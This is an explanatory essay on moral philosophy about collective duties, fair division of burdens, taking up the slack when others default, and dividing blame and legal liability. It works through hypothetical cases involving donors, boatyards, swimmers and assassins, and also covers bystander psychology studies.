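Suppose three donors, Dana, Eli and Farah, can each give $10 million to a vaccination programme that might end an outbreak. The programme has a 10% chance of success with $10 million, a 30% chance with $20 million and a 60% chance with $30 million. More money would not help, because the remaining risk is that the virus will mutate. Success would save 10,000 lives, so the third gift would save 3,000 lives on average.

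There are at least four views of what the donors owe:

| What do the donors owe? | All three give, but the outbreak continues | Only Dana and Eli give, and the outbreak continues | Only Dana and Eli give, and the outbreak ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, an end to the outbreak | Not fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Fulfilled, though Farah did nothing towards it |
| Together, $30 million for the programme | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Not fulfilled |
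| Separately, $10 million each | All have fulfilled their duties | Dana and Eli have, Farah has not | Dana and Eli have, Farah has not |
| Separately, readiness to give if enough others will | All have fulfilled their duties, if they were ready | Dana and Eli have, and Farah probably has not | Dana and Eli have, and Farah probably has not |

On Björnsson's analysis, the donors owe at most an attempt to end the outbreak, since even if they cared perfectly, there would be a 40% chance of failure. If all three cared and had no better use for the money, they would fund the programme in full, so that is what they owe together. Van de Poel and Sand's standard also implies that the donors are not responsible for ending the outbreak, because a failure that is 40% likely is hardly abnormal.

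Aas might disagree, since he requires only that the members' readiness would make success likely enough, and a 60% chance may be enough. The donors would then have a duty to end the outbreak. If they all gave and the virus mutated, he would have to say either that they had failed in that duty without being to blame or that they had never been able to succeed.

Hindriks would ask whether each gift improves the chances by enough to justify its cost. With so many lives at stake, Dana, Eli and Farah probably each have a duty to give. Dana and Eli may have that duty even if they know that Farah will refuse, because the second gift still raises the chance from 10% to 30%. If the programme could not start without the full $30 million, their gifts would achieve nothing without Farah's, and Hindriks would say that they had no reason to make them. Torpman could say that they still had a reason, but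 that it would be easily outweighed, since $10 million could save many lives elsewhere.

The view that the donors together owe $30 million seems to fit the original case best. They can make sure that the programme gets the money, but they can't stop the virus from changing. If only two of them give, it is natural to say that the three together have left the programme underfunded, which a list of separate duties would not capture. The donors might instead owe an end to the outbreak if they had publicly guaranteed one, or only their separate gifts if each had pledged $10 million without having heard of the others.

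The answer also depends on how likely the programme is to succeed. If full funding gave it a 99% chance of ending the outbreak, we would naturally say that the donors had a duty to end the outbreak, and a mutation would be more like the storm that causes a careful transport director to fail. There is probably no exact percentage at which a duty to fund the programme becomes a duty to end the outbreak.

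## How large is each agent's part, and does it grow when others do nothing?

If Dana, Eli and Farah together owe the vaccination programme $30 million, their duty fixes the total but not how much each of them gives. They could fulfil it by giving $10 million each. If Dana is rich enough to give more, they could also fulfil it with $20 million from her and $5 million from each of the others.

Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that nearly all collective duties are like this. He imagines a student Climate Society with three members, Aisha, Betty and Carlos, that ought to organise a protest. They need to get permission from the authorities, run a social media campaign and paint a banner. They can divide these tasks in six ways if each member takes one, and in 27 ways if a member can take several or none. Any of these would produce the protest. So the society's duty doesn't imply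 that Carlos ought to paint the banner, unless one adds a premise about how the members should divide the work. Schulz calls such a premise a distributive scheme.

Schulz compares dividing a shared task to sharing a birthday cake. Ten guests may together have a claim to the whole cake, but one of them, Fernando, has a claim to a tenth only if the guests should get equal slices. Perhaps the hungriest guest should get the most, or they should draw lots. Choosing between these methods is a question of justice, and Schulz thinks the same is true of choosing who does what in a shared task.

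Lawford-Smith treats the gap between what humanity must do and what each person must do as a reason to doubt collective duties, while Schulz thinks it shows only that such duties need a distributive scheme.

Sometimes an organisation has already settled who does what. In another of Schulz's cases, a person is struggling in the water 300 metres from the shore, and it takes at least three people to man the lifeboat. The regular crew would take their usual places, but if only bystanders are there, they have to work out who steers and who pulls the swimmer aboard. The crew needed a distributive scheme too, but someone chose it earlier, when setting up the roles and filling them.

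Schwenkenbecher treats the division of burdens as a secondary matter. She thinks people may sometimes cut their contribution to a colleague's farewell present if others are not paying their fair share, but that this is harder to justify when someone's life is at stake. Schulz accepts that an unfair division need not cancel a shared duty, but he points out that the people who share it still have to know their parts. How much the division matters depends on how much time they have. The bystanders at the lifeboat should accept any division that works, whereas people with a year to complete a task have time to argue about fairness.

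### Four ways to divide a bill

Suppose the three boatyards on Forest Lake have stopped using the solvent, but removing what has settled on the lake bed will cost £120,000. North, the largest yard, makes a profit of £350,000 a year, East makes £150,000 and South makes £100,000. Over the years North has put 200 litres of solvent into the lake, East 400 and South 600. All three saved money by buying the cheap solvent, but South passed most of its savings on to its customers. North and South have each kept £10,000 of their savings, and East £20,000.

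| How the yards divide the £120,000 | North pays | East pays | South pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| By ability (in proportion to profit) | £70,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| By past causation (in proportion to solvent) | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| By benefit (in proportion to savings kept) | £30,000 | £60,000 | £30,000 |

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but they don't account for differences between the yards. Division by ability is most natural when people are simply well placed to help. Finley (2023) observes in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that if one swimmer can save two children as easily as another can save one, the first should save two, other things being equal.

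Division by past causation reflects the idea that people should clean up their own mess. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, assigns such cases to corrective justice, which she separates from the duties of people who did not create a problem but can help to solve it. The idea is weaker here than usual because the yards could not have known what the solvent was doing. It would be much stronger for any solvent that South kept dumping after it found out.

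Benefit does not easily justify charging the yards the whole bill. If they should pay because nobody should profit from a harm, then each owes only what it saved, which comes to £40,000 in total and leaves £80,000 unpaid. The yards could first give up their savings and then divide the rest by ability. North would pay about £57,000, East £40,000 and South about £23,000.

Letting the yards vote would not be neutral, because East and South both pay least when the bill is divided by ability, and they could outvote North. The philosopher David Owen, who writes about how states should share the protection of refugees, suggests treating as fair whatever is agreed through an impartial process. Stemplowska calls this sensible but doubts that it would work when the parties disagree deeply about what is fair. Schulz notes that writers on climate justice, such as Simon Caney and Henry Shue, have discussed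 principles for sharing burdens much more explicitly than most writers on collective duties, and he thinks the general theory could borrow from them.

People can often tell that an agent has defaulted without first agreeing on a scheme. Stemplowska makes this point about states that take in very few refugees, which fall short on any reasonable view of their fair share. Similarly, South owes at least £20,000 under every scheme in the table, so it has not done its part if it pays nothing.

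### Singer and Murphy on other people's defaults

Suppose the yards agree to pay £40,000 each, and North and East pay but South refuses. North and East have done their duty if each yard owed only its own part, but if the three together owe a clean lake, North and East may have to find another £40,000 between them. The law has rules for debtors whose co-debtor does not pay, but philosophers have mostly discussed the problem when writing about famines and drowning children.

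Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) when war and a cyclone had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. He considers a donor who reasons that £5 from everyone in similar circumstances would be enough, and that nobody has to give more than anyone else in the same position, so nobody owes more than £5. Singer replies that this conclusion follows only if everyone else actually gives £5. They will not, so giving more than £5 will prevent more suffering.

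Singer puts the cost of keeping the refugees alive for a year at £464 million. About 93 million people could cover this by giving £5 each. If only a tenth of them gave, each would have to give £50. Singer's principle might require them to give more than that. Its weaker version requires people to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, while the stronger version requires this unless they would sacrifice something of comparable importance.

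A donor's duty still depends on what others give, and it grows when they give less. Singer says that people who give late and can see how much is still needed don't have to give more than that. If everyone gave the maximum at once, each expecting the others to give nothing, they would raise too much, but only because they were mistaken about what the others would give.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, allows each agent's part to shrink or grow much less. He thinks the real problem with utilitarianism, which requires people to do whatever produces the most good, is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply when others do not. Under his proposed compliance condition, nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone did their part. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, applies this to two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning.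 Each could save a child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. On Murphy's view, Jane must save one child but does not have to save the other.

Murphy regards beneficence as a collective duty, held by everyone who is in a position to help, and derives each person's duty from it as a fair share. So a group can owe an outcome even though the members who have done their shares owe nothing more. When John walks away, he and Jane together fail to save both children, but Jane has done all she had to do. On Singer's view, Jane's power to save the second child is enough to give her a duty to do it, without any shared duty. Whether people must take up the slack therefore depends on more than whether they share a duty to bring about the outcome.

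David Miller reaches a conclusion close to Murphy's. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), he considers agents who share responsibility for averting a harm and can divide the work fairly. Stemplowska reports that, on his view, nobody may force people to do more than their fair share, though they still have a humanitarian obligation to do more. He argues partly that someone who refuses to help is a moral agent responsible for the failure, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the way. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply in *Partial Compliance Theory* that we do not normally leave people without help just because the person who wronged them is responsible for their plight.

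### Objections to fixed shares

The most obvious objection to Murphy is that Jane should save the second child. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, says that refusing to take up the slack when people are in dire need would often show callous disregard. Critics also have more theoretical objections.

One of them concerns when the shares are fixed. Suppose one adult arrives at a pond full of drowning children at 10.05, another arrives twenty seconds later, and others keep coming. Each arrival would reduce everyone's fair share, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska see no non-arbitrary moment to stop counting. They suggest that defenders of fair shares could instead recalculate the shares whenever the situation changes. If ten adults have to save ten children and five adults leave, the other five would then each have to save two. Murphy rejects this amendment because it would increase the duties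 of the rest when some people fail to do their share.

Stemplowska also argues that fixed shares give the wrong result when less remains to be done. If ten adults ought to save one child each, and one of them easily saves all ten children, it would be bizarre for the other nine to still have a duty to save a child. One could reply that they have no such duty because no child is left to save, but Stemplowska thinks anyone who says this concedes that a person's duty depends on what others have left undone. Murphy could give a better reply, which is that the compliance condition only sets a maximum on what people owe, so they can owe less. Someone whose burden becomes lighter has no complaint of unfairness, so it is not arbitrary to let duties shrink but not grow.

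The ceiling is harder to defend against another of Stemplowska's arguments. Nobody thinks we may ignore orphaned children because their parents were killed by a murderer rather than a disease. So wrongdoing can add to what innocent people have to do, and it is hard to see why a killing should do so but a refusal to help should not. Stemplowska quotes the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who holds that the case for saving the extra person is the same as in any other rescue, namely that he desperately needs help and helping him is easy.

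Horton accepts that it is unfair to demand more of people because others have defaulted. Murphy had some doubt about this, reasoning that a principle that makes the same demand of everyone treats nobody unfairly in the standard sense. Horton disagrees and gives the example of Jake, a prisoner who does a month's extra work in return for extra rations. The warden then tells him he must work another month to get them. This is unfair to Jake even if the warden cheats every prisoner in the same way. Similarly, Horton says, fairness requires everyone who *should* contribute to bear part of the burden, not only those who do.

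But an unfair demand can be justified. Horton argues that the unfairness matters little when the extra burden is small, and matters more as the burden grows. Jane must save the second child, since a life matters far more than a little unfairness, but in some cases the burden may be so great that the unfairness makes the demand unjustified.

Even supporters of a duty to take up the slack do not think it always applies. Stemplowska defends it only where someone is in dire need. She doubts that lecturers must mark the exams their colleagues have neglected, or that parents must do other parents' share of tidying up after a school event, even though each group has a duty to finish the job. Owen defends the duty more broadly, arguing that if members of a community fail to set up a system that makes everyone do their share, they cannot simply let the people they were supposed to help suffer for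 it. This seems right about states and refugees, but it might also require lecturers to mark their colleagues' exams.

All this assumes that extra effort achieves something. In Known Reluctance, where everyone defaults, Alice cannot take up the slack, because one person's restraint would not save the fish.

### Whose fault is the unfairness?

Finley agrees with Murphy that people who take up the slack bear an unfair burden, but blames the people who default, whom Finley calls burden dumpers, rather than the principle that asks others to step in. If you and I find two children in a pond and I leave you to save both, I wrong the child I should have saved, even though she survives, and I also wrong you. This is the no-burden-dumping intuition, and it removes the worry that asking others to take up the slack excuses defaulters.

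Another objection, made by L. Jonathan Cohen, is that defaulters could rely on the duty to take up the slack. If a conscientious stranger can be expected to save both children, I may seem to have no duty to save either. Finley replies that "expected" has two meanings. I can predict that the stranger will save both, but she is initially morally required to save only one. My refusal adds to her duty without reducing mine. Cohen might still be right that knowing others will step in tempts people to do nothing, and Finley admits that his argument may not answer that psychological point.

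When there are several defaulters, it is harder to say whom each has burdened. In Finley's main case, six children are drowning, and three equally good swimmers, Smith, Jones and a narrator, can each save two easily and three at most. Smith and Jones do nothing, so the narrator saves three. Jones points out that if he had helped while Smith refused, he and the narrator would have had to save three each. The narrator would have saved three either way, so Jones claims to have added nothing to the narrator's burden, and Smith can make the same claim.

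Finley's answer resembles Goodin's point about excuses. If Smith and Jones each held one of the two ingredients of an antidote the narrator needed, Smith's refusal would excuse Jones only if Jones had offered his own. Finley concludes that people play a role in dumping burdens when they had a fair opportunity to respond properly to the moral reasons but didn't, and their failures together are enough to impose the extra burden. The NESS test supports the same verdict about the swimmers, because either refusal alone is sufficient to leave the narrator with a third child. The fair-opportunity condition is still needed to excuse someone who failed to help because of a sudden cramp.

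Finley applies the argument to migrants in the Mediterranean. In 2013 a boat carrying about 500 people sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 died. Italy began a naval rescue programme, found it expensive, and asked the rest of the European Union to help. Finley then imagines that France and Spain each refuse, and that Italy's burden would shrink only if both helped. Each country can give the same excuse as Jones, and the excuse fails for the same reason.

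But states can usually choose whom to help. If France starts contributing to a Bulgarian rescue programme instead, Finley thinks Italy can no longer complain about France, even though Italy's burden is as heavy as before. He accepts this because France would otherwise have to satisfy every overburdened rescuer at once. Still, this is a slightly odd result for a complaint about burdens, because it means Italy was objecting to France not doing its share anywhere, which France can fix without doing anything for Italy.

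### Five swimmers and ten people

Suppose a ferry capsizes near a beach and leaves ten people in the water. Five equally strong swimmers are on the beach. Each can bring in up to four people, one at a time, and every trip is tiring but safe. If the swimmers divide the work equally, each makes two trips, but two of them walk away.

| View | What must the remaining three do? | How many people do they save? |
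|---|---|---|
| Singer | Go on until nobody is left in the water | Ten |
| Murphy | Make two trips each; further trips are optional | Six, if they do no more than they must |
| Miller | Make two trips each as a matter of justice, and more as a humanitarian obligation that nobody may enforce | Ten, if they meet both demands |
| Horton | Go on, because the extra cost is small compared with a life | Ten |
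| Stemplowska | Save everyone, and share the extra trips fairly if this doesn't endanger the rescue | Ten |
| Finley | Save as many as they can at reasonable cost; the two who left have wronged them | Ten |

Three swimmers cannot divide ten rescues equally. Two must make three trips each and the third must make four, so they need another rule for deciding who makes the extra trip. They could draw lots, but if that would take too long, whoever is nearest should go.

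Murphy's view looks worst when we change the reason for the shortage. Suppose the two people who left had stayed but could not swim. If everyone able to help did their part, the other three would have to save all ten people, so the compliance condition would let morality demand three or four trips from each of them. The three swimmers face the same trips in both cases, and the same people will drown if they stop. Yet Murphy's view lets them stop after six rescues only if the other two left. The three have reason to be angry with the two who left them an unfair burden, but the unfairness seems a poor reason to let four strangers drown.

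The views differ less if the extra trips are dangerous. Suppose each swimmer's third trip carries a one in twenty risk of death. Singer's weaker principle would not require the trip, because that risk is a morally significant sacrifice. His stronger principle might, since the swimmer would be accepting a small risk of death to save someone who would otherwise certainly die. For Horton, the unfairness now matters more, and it could be enough to mean that the swimmer has no duty to go. Finley would ask whether the risk is more than a rescuer can reasonably be required to bear, and he leaves open where that limit lies.

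If instead each swimmer could save only three people, the three who stayed could save at most nine, and one person would drown. On Finley's account, the three would have done all they owed, and only the two who left would have wronged the person who drowned.

### Making others do their part

Before making any extra trips, the three swimmers should presumably shout to the other two to come back. Schwenkenbecher holds that even members who do not need to act themselves have a duty to establish and promote a common effort. For example, if eleven swimmers were available for the ten people, the one left over might still have to call the others together.

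How much Schwenkenbecher asks of people depends on the group. Her *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium* (2023) distinguishes strongly collective obligations from the weakly collective obligations of large, scattered groups. People usually have strongly collective obligations only in small groups whose members know what is going on and can talk to one another. Only these obligations may require members to take up the slack. The swimmers on the beach are a small group of this kind, and the world's carbon emitters are a large, scattered one. The distinction helps to explain why Murphy's limit seems callous when applied to the swimmers and more reasonable for a donor who is one of millions, though for Singer neither distance nor numbers reduce what people owe.

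Schwenkenbecher adds that members may sometimes use force to get others to comply. Unlike doing the defaulters' work for them, pressing them to do it restores the fair division, because it makes them do only what they already owed. But pressing isn't always better, since dragging two unwilling swimmers into the water might take longer than making the extra trips. The boatyards have more time, so North and East could press South by threatening to tell its customers that it has refused to pay.

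It is more controversial whether anyone may force people who have already done their fair share to do more. Stemplowska discusses this question for states and refugees. At the time, the United Nations estimated that developing regions hosted 85% of the refugees under its refugee agency's mandate. Matthias Hoesch argues that nobody may coerce others to do more than they do themselves. He also thinks a state that has taken in its fair share must still accept refugees who reach its border if it cannot send them anywhere safe. But he thinks it may try to stop more from reaching the border.

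Stemplowska objects to this second claim with a version of the drowning case. Ten people are in a lake, and ten rescuers each have a zone in which they must save anyone who arrives. On a strict reading of Hoesch's view, a rescuer who has saved one person may fence off his zone so that nobody else can reach it, even if he knows that the other nine rescuers will save no one. She considers this clearly unacceptable. She suggests that Hoesch may have meant only refugees who are already safe and want to move to another country, but doubts that his reasons support a permission that narrow.

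On coercion, Stemplowska imagines two states, Fair and Slacker. Fair has taken in its share of refugees and Slacker has taken in very few. Slacker could protect the remaining refugees itself but won't, and it could instead force Fair to protect them. She argues that Slacker wrongs Fair by forcing it, but that Fair must not resist, because Fair owes the refugees protection. She compares this with a theft that the owner could stop only by shooting a bystander. The owner has to let the thief go, but the thief still wrongs the owner.

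She concludes that Fair has two claims to compensation against Slacker, one for having to take up the slack and another for being forced to. Likewise, if North and East pay South's £40,000 so that the clean-up of the lake can go ahead, South owes them that money, and would owe them more if it had bullied them into paying.

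## If the outcome is not achieved, who is to blame and for what?

On a simple view, people are to blame for whatever they had a duty to do and did not do. Suppose all three neighbours at Forest Lake keep using the solvent without an excuse, and the fish die. If each neighbour had only a duty to contribute, she is to blame for not getting rid of her solvent safely. If the three shared a duty to save the fish, they are also to blame together for the fish's death.

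| What happens | Who is to blame if each has only a duty to contribute? | What changes if they also share a duty to save the fish? |
|---|---|---|
| All three carry on, and the fish die | Each, for carrying on | The three are also to blame together for the death of the fish |
| Alice stops, the others carry on, and the fish die | Bertha and Claudia, for carrying on | The three have failed, but not through any fault of Alice's |
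| Only Claudia carries on, and the fish survive | Claudia, for carrying on | Nothing |
| All three stop, but an unforeseeable disease kills the fish | Nobody | Nothing |

The second row is the difficult one because, on Björnsson's notion of obligation, the three neighbours are blameworthy for not fulfilling their obligation, yet it would be unfair to blame Alice, who did her part. So if the three are to blame together, it can't follow that each of them is to blame. People talk this way about other groups, as when they say that a quartet played badly although the cellist was perfect.

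It seems more accurate to blame Bertha and Claudia for the death of the fish. Once Alice had stopped, either of them could have saved the fish without the other. Alice's good conduct therefore makes their position worse, at least if they knew about it. She might still be to blame for something smaller, such as never telling Claudia about the solvent.

### Blame for the outcome without a duty to bring it about

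*On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) argues that an unorganised group can be collectively responsible for something without having violated a collective duty. The paper therefore rejects what it calls Type-Symmetry, the view that each type of responsibility entails the violation of the same type of all-things-considered duty, meaning a duty that still holds after one has weighed everything relevant. Type-Symmetry is plausible because holding people accountable seems to involve complaining that they ignored a moral demand, and one would expect the complaint to go to whoever was under that demand.

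In *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, Blomberg and Hindriks describe two criminals who are separately watching the same bank. One wants the money behind the counter and the other wants the customers' jewellery and phones. Neither dares to go in alone, because the customers might overpower the first robber and the staff might call the police on the second. Each has worked out what the other is planning. The first goes in, expecting the second to follow, and both robberies succeed. Although the two never agreed on anything, Blomberg and Hindriks consider each of them blameworthy for both robberies, because each knowingly made the other's possible. They call this collective responsibility, their term for any case in which several agents are responsible for the same outcome.

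The robbers seem to have broken individual duties. A defender of Type-Symmetry could reply that they also broke a shared one. If both had cared as they should, nobody would have robbed the bank or its customers, so on Björnsson's test they shared an obligation not to bring the robberies about. This reply preserves Type-Symmetry, but the shared duty adds very little here, because each robber's own duties already prohibited everything he did.

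Sceptics about shared duties struggled to explain why the neighbours did wrong by letting the fish die. If Type-Symmetry is false, they can say that each neighbour broke only her own duties, such as the duty to show that she was ready to stop, but that all three are still responsible for the resulting death. They should mean that each neighbour is responsible, not that the group is. If there is no point in making demands on a group that cannot make decisions, as Collins argued, there seems to be equally little point in blaming it.

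The three donors and their vaccination programme raise a similar problem. They had a duty to give the programme $30 million, but not a duty to end the outbreak. Suppose all three refuse to pay and 10,000 people die. If scientists later discover that the vaccine would have failed because the virus had mutated, the donors are to blame only for refusing. But if the vaccine would have worked, it would be strange to blame them for refusing and not for the deaths, since they knew that people would probably die if they refused. So agents who had only a duty to contribute can sometimes be to blame for the outcome as well, and blaming people for an outcome does not prove that they had a duty to prevent it.

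### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's responsibility never shrinks merely because others are responsible too. On his view, if all three neighbours are to blame for the death of the fish, it does not follow that each bears only a third of the blame. He complained that talk of sharing responsibility makes it sound like a pie, with smaller slices when more people are involved. Alex Kaiserman, who revised Zimmerman's argument in 2021, calls thinking of responsibility this way the pie fallacy.

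Suppose someone deliberately causes a disaster with the help of several accomplices. Blomberg and Hindriks see no reason why that person would be any more or less to blame if robots had made the accomplices' contributions instead. This counts against treating blame as a pie, because the person would then get all of it when working with robots and only a slice when working with people.

Kaiserman agrees that the pie fallacy is a fallacy. In his view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on that person, the outcome and the relations between them. Three things matter: how much the person's action contributed to causing the outcome, how far the person acted freely, and how far they could foresee what would happen. He disagrees with Zimmerman about the first of these, and uses three cases to show why:

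- **One Assassin:** A shoots V, and the shot kills V.
- **Two Assassins:** A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either shot would have been enough to kill V.
- **Two Assassins (Hardy Victim):** A and B shoot V at the same moment, but V is unusually tough, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

Zimmerman thinks that A is equally responsible in all three cases. Kaiserman thinks that A is less responsible in the third. In the second case, A's shot is just as sufficient for the death as it was when A acted alone, and B's shot is sufficient too, so V's death is in effect wholly due to each of them. In the third case, neither shot is sufficient on its own. The two shots form a single minimal sufficient set, and A's shot contributes only part of what makes that set sufficient, so V dies only partly because of A.

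B's responsibility plays no role in this argument, although the argument may look like the pie again. A's responsibility would be the same if B had reasonably believed that the gun was loaded with blanks, and so was not responsible at all, or even if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself on a shelf.

Zimmerman answered that every shot depends on other conditions to kill, since A could not have killed V if there had been a wall between them or if V had worn a bulletproof vest. He saw no reason why it should matter that one of these conditions is somebody else's action. Kaiserman replies that when we assign responsibility, we treat the missing wall as part of the background and the second shot as a cause. Following J. L. Mackie, he says that the background is whatever is normal, which can mean what usually happens, what works as designed or what the rules permit.

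These senses of "normal" can conflict. Suppose people have dumped solvent in another lake for decades, and a newcomer adds just enough to kill the fish. The newcomer is fully responsible for the death if we treat the old dumping as background because it is usual, but only partly responsible if we treat it as a cause because it is wrong. The second answer seems better here, since otherwise the old polluters could escape responsibility by polluting regularly, but Kaiserman admits that it is hard to say in general what belongs in the background.

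The same approach also works for Forest Lake. If only Bertha and Claudia carry on polluting, they resemble the two assassins with the hardy victim, and each is partly responsible. If Alice carries on as well, there are three pairs of polluters, each sufficient to kill the fish, and Bertha's part in each of her pairs is as large as before. If the members of a pair contribute equally, it is natural to say that each neighbour who carries on is half responsible, whether two of them do so or all three. With three polluters, the shares add up to one and a half, so Bertha cannot reduce her responsibility by pointing out that Alice joined in.

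Being less responsible for an outcome does not always mean deserving less blame. The assassin did not know that killing his victim would take two bullets, and Kaiserman allows that he may be just as blameworthy as if he had acted alone. Compensation differs from both responsibility and blame because the boatyards' clean-up bill is a fixed amount, £120,000, so when one yard pays more, the others can pay less. This may be part of why it is tempting to treat responsibility as a pie to be divided, but paying a third of the bill does not show that a yard deserves only a third of the blame.

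People can also make the mistake about an organisation and its members, by assuming that if a company is fully to blame for a disaster, there is nothing left to blame its managers for. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failures throughout the company. Prosecutors charged seven people with manslaughter, but the case collapsed, partly because communication within the company was so poor that the prosecution could not prove the defendants knew about earlier incidents with open doors. Philip Pettit uses the disaster as an example of how a company might be responsible even if no individual is.

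Kaiserman suspects that one can usually find responsible individuals by looking further back in time. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but had control over the drinking. Similarly, managers who could not have foreseen that a particular ferry would sail with its doors open may be to blame for never setting up a system that would have warned them. They would then have broken an earlier duty to contribute to the ships' safety. But each manager might reasonably have believed that another department was dealing with the problem, in which case the company alone might be to blame. This is consistent with Type-Symmetry, because a company is an agent and can have duties of its own.

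### How people judge members of a team

Psychologists have tested whether people treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among those involved. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) showed people the results of a game show in which each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. A team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. All the teams in question had lost, and A had always failed.

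A got less blame when B succeeded than when everyone failed, presumably because B had already done what the team needed from the pair. So people did not simply divide the blame among those who failed, which would have given A more whenever a teammate succeeded. When C and D both succeeded, A got more blame than when everyone failed, since A could then have won the game for the team. Bertha is in a similar position after Alice stops.

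Some of this research starts from a measure of responsibility by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. An agent's responsibility on this measure is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on what the agent did. It reverses Kaiserman's ranking of the assassins:

| Case | Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern |
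|---|---|---|---|
| One Assassin | Fully responsible | Fully responsible | 1 |
| Two Assassins | Fully responsible | Fully responsible | 1/2 |
| Two Assassins (Hardy Victim) | Fully responsible | Partly responsible | 1 |

Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy because they say that responsibility is more diffuse when a motion passes by 9–0 than by 5–4. This is a little unfair to their measure, which makes each of the five voters in a 5–4 majority fully responsible and so doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility among them.

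Ordinary judgements seem closer to Kaiserman's on this point. Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe a study by Barbara Spellman and Alexandra Kincannon in which two people shoot a victim at the same time. Participants rated the shooters as causing the death to a greater extent when either shot would have been enough to kill than when both were needed. But a shot that can kill by itself is presumably also a better shot, and this may have influenced the ratings.

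Lagnado and Gerstenberg think that people combine how close the agent came to making a difference, which the 1/(*N* + 1) measure captures, with how critical the agent's contribution seemed beforehand. In an experiment with the dot-clicking game, each participant made 36 judgements, and a weighted average of the two factors explained 81% of the variation in them. The most revealing cases were teams of two in which both players failed. If one success was enough, player A could have won the game for the team. If the team needed both, A's success would have changed nothing, because B failed too. Participants nevertheless held A *more* responsible for the loss in the second case, where the team could not have won without A.

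*Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado 2013) reports a different experiment, which bears on people who do their part in a failing group. Participants judged teams of three athletes who competed one after another. Each athlete could score up to ten points, and the team needed fifteen to qualify, so the third could not save the team if the first two had scored less than five between them. Participants still blamed the third athlete less for the loss if he performed well than if he performed badly. They also blamed him less when the loss was already certain, but only if they had learned that he knew his teammates' scores. Similarly, many philosophers say of Known Reluctance that Alice has an excuse for carrying on if she knows that stopping would be useless, but not if it merely happens to be useless.

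The later paper *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) compared several explanations of why people judge, in advance, that one member of a team is more critical than another. The most successful explanation was that people consider how likely it is, if the team wins, that it would have lost without that member. They seem to ignore how likely the member is to be the reason for a loss. In the second of two new experiments, this explanation fitted the judgements of 50 out of 70 participants better than any rival. It also implies that people see a member as more critical if that member is more likely to succeed.

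Our expectations of someone are a poor guide to their duty. As Lagnado and Gerstenberg point out, we may expect an incompetent parent to fail to look after a child, but the parent still has a duty to do so. Their experiments give two further reasons for caution. Some participants considered only how critical a player was, while others considered only how close the player came to making a difference. And when the researchers replaced the players with parts of a machine and asked how far each part caused the result, the answers were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.95. Machine parts have no duties, so these judgements may be less about morality than about which part of a system best explains its failure.

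### What bystanders do

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané studied what people do when others could also help. Students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Then one speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Some students believed that only they were listening, while others believed that one or four other people could also hear. They could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

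| Number of people the student thought could hear | Students who went for help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one would go, if all were equally likely to and decided independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Darley and Latané attributed the fall in the middle column to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others are present. But the last column shows that a real victim would have been about equally likely to get help from somebody in all three cases. With more bystanders, the group was about as likely to bring about the outcome even though each student was much less likely to contribute.

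Studies outside the laboratory are more encouraging. Irving Piliavin and colleagues (1969), in *Good Samaritanism*, had a man with a cane collapse on New York subway trains, and passengers helped him without prompting in 62 of 65 trials. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. These results are compatible with the laboratory findings, since help can be more likely to come from a crowd than from a lone bystander even if each person in the crowd is less likely to help.

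None of this shows that people owe less when others are present. The students who stayed in their rooms may have felt less responsible, but that is not an excuse. What other people are likely to do can still affect a person's duty, because it affects how much good her help will do. If four other listeners each have a 31% chance of going for help, there is a 23% chance that none of them will and a fifth listener's help will make the difference, whereas a lone listener's help is certain to. This difference would matter if helping were dangerous or expensive, but the students only had to walk down a corridor.

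## How do laws and safety regimes assign the two duties?

When three companies borrow money together, the bank does not want each to assume that the others will repay it. So lenders and borrowers often agree in advance what each borrower owes, and legal rules cover what happens if one cannot pay. Governments face similar choices when they agree to limit climate change or allow a company to build or run something dangerous.

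### Three boatyards and a loan

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, publishes model rules called the Principles of International Commercial Contracts (2016). The rules apply when the parties to a contract choose them, and judges can use them to interpret or supplement national law, but they are not themselves the law of any country.

UNIDROIT's *Chapter 11* distinguishes two main kinds of obligation. Suppose North, East and South, the boatyards on Forest Lake, borrow £90,000 together from a bank under these rules, and South then becomes insolvent. If the yards' obligations are separate, each owes only its own share. With equal shares, North and East pay £30,000 each, and the bank loses the remaining £30,000.

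If their obligations are joint and several, each yard owes the whole £90,000, though the bank can collect it only once. The loan would then work as follows:

1. The bank demands £90,000 from North, and North pays. East and South now owe the bank nothing.
2. Among themselves, the yards bear equal shares unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. North has paid £60,000 too much, so it can claim £30,000 from East and £30,000 from South.
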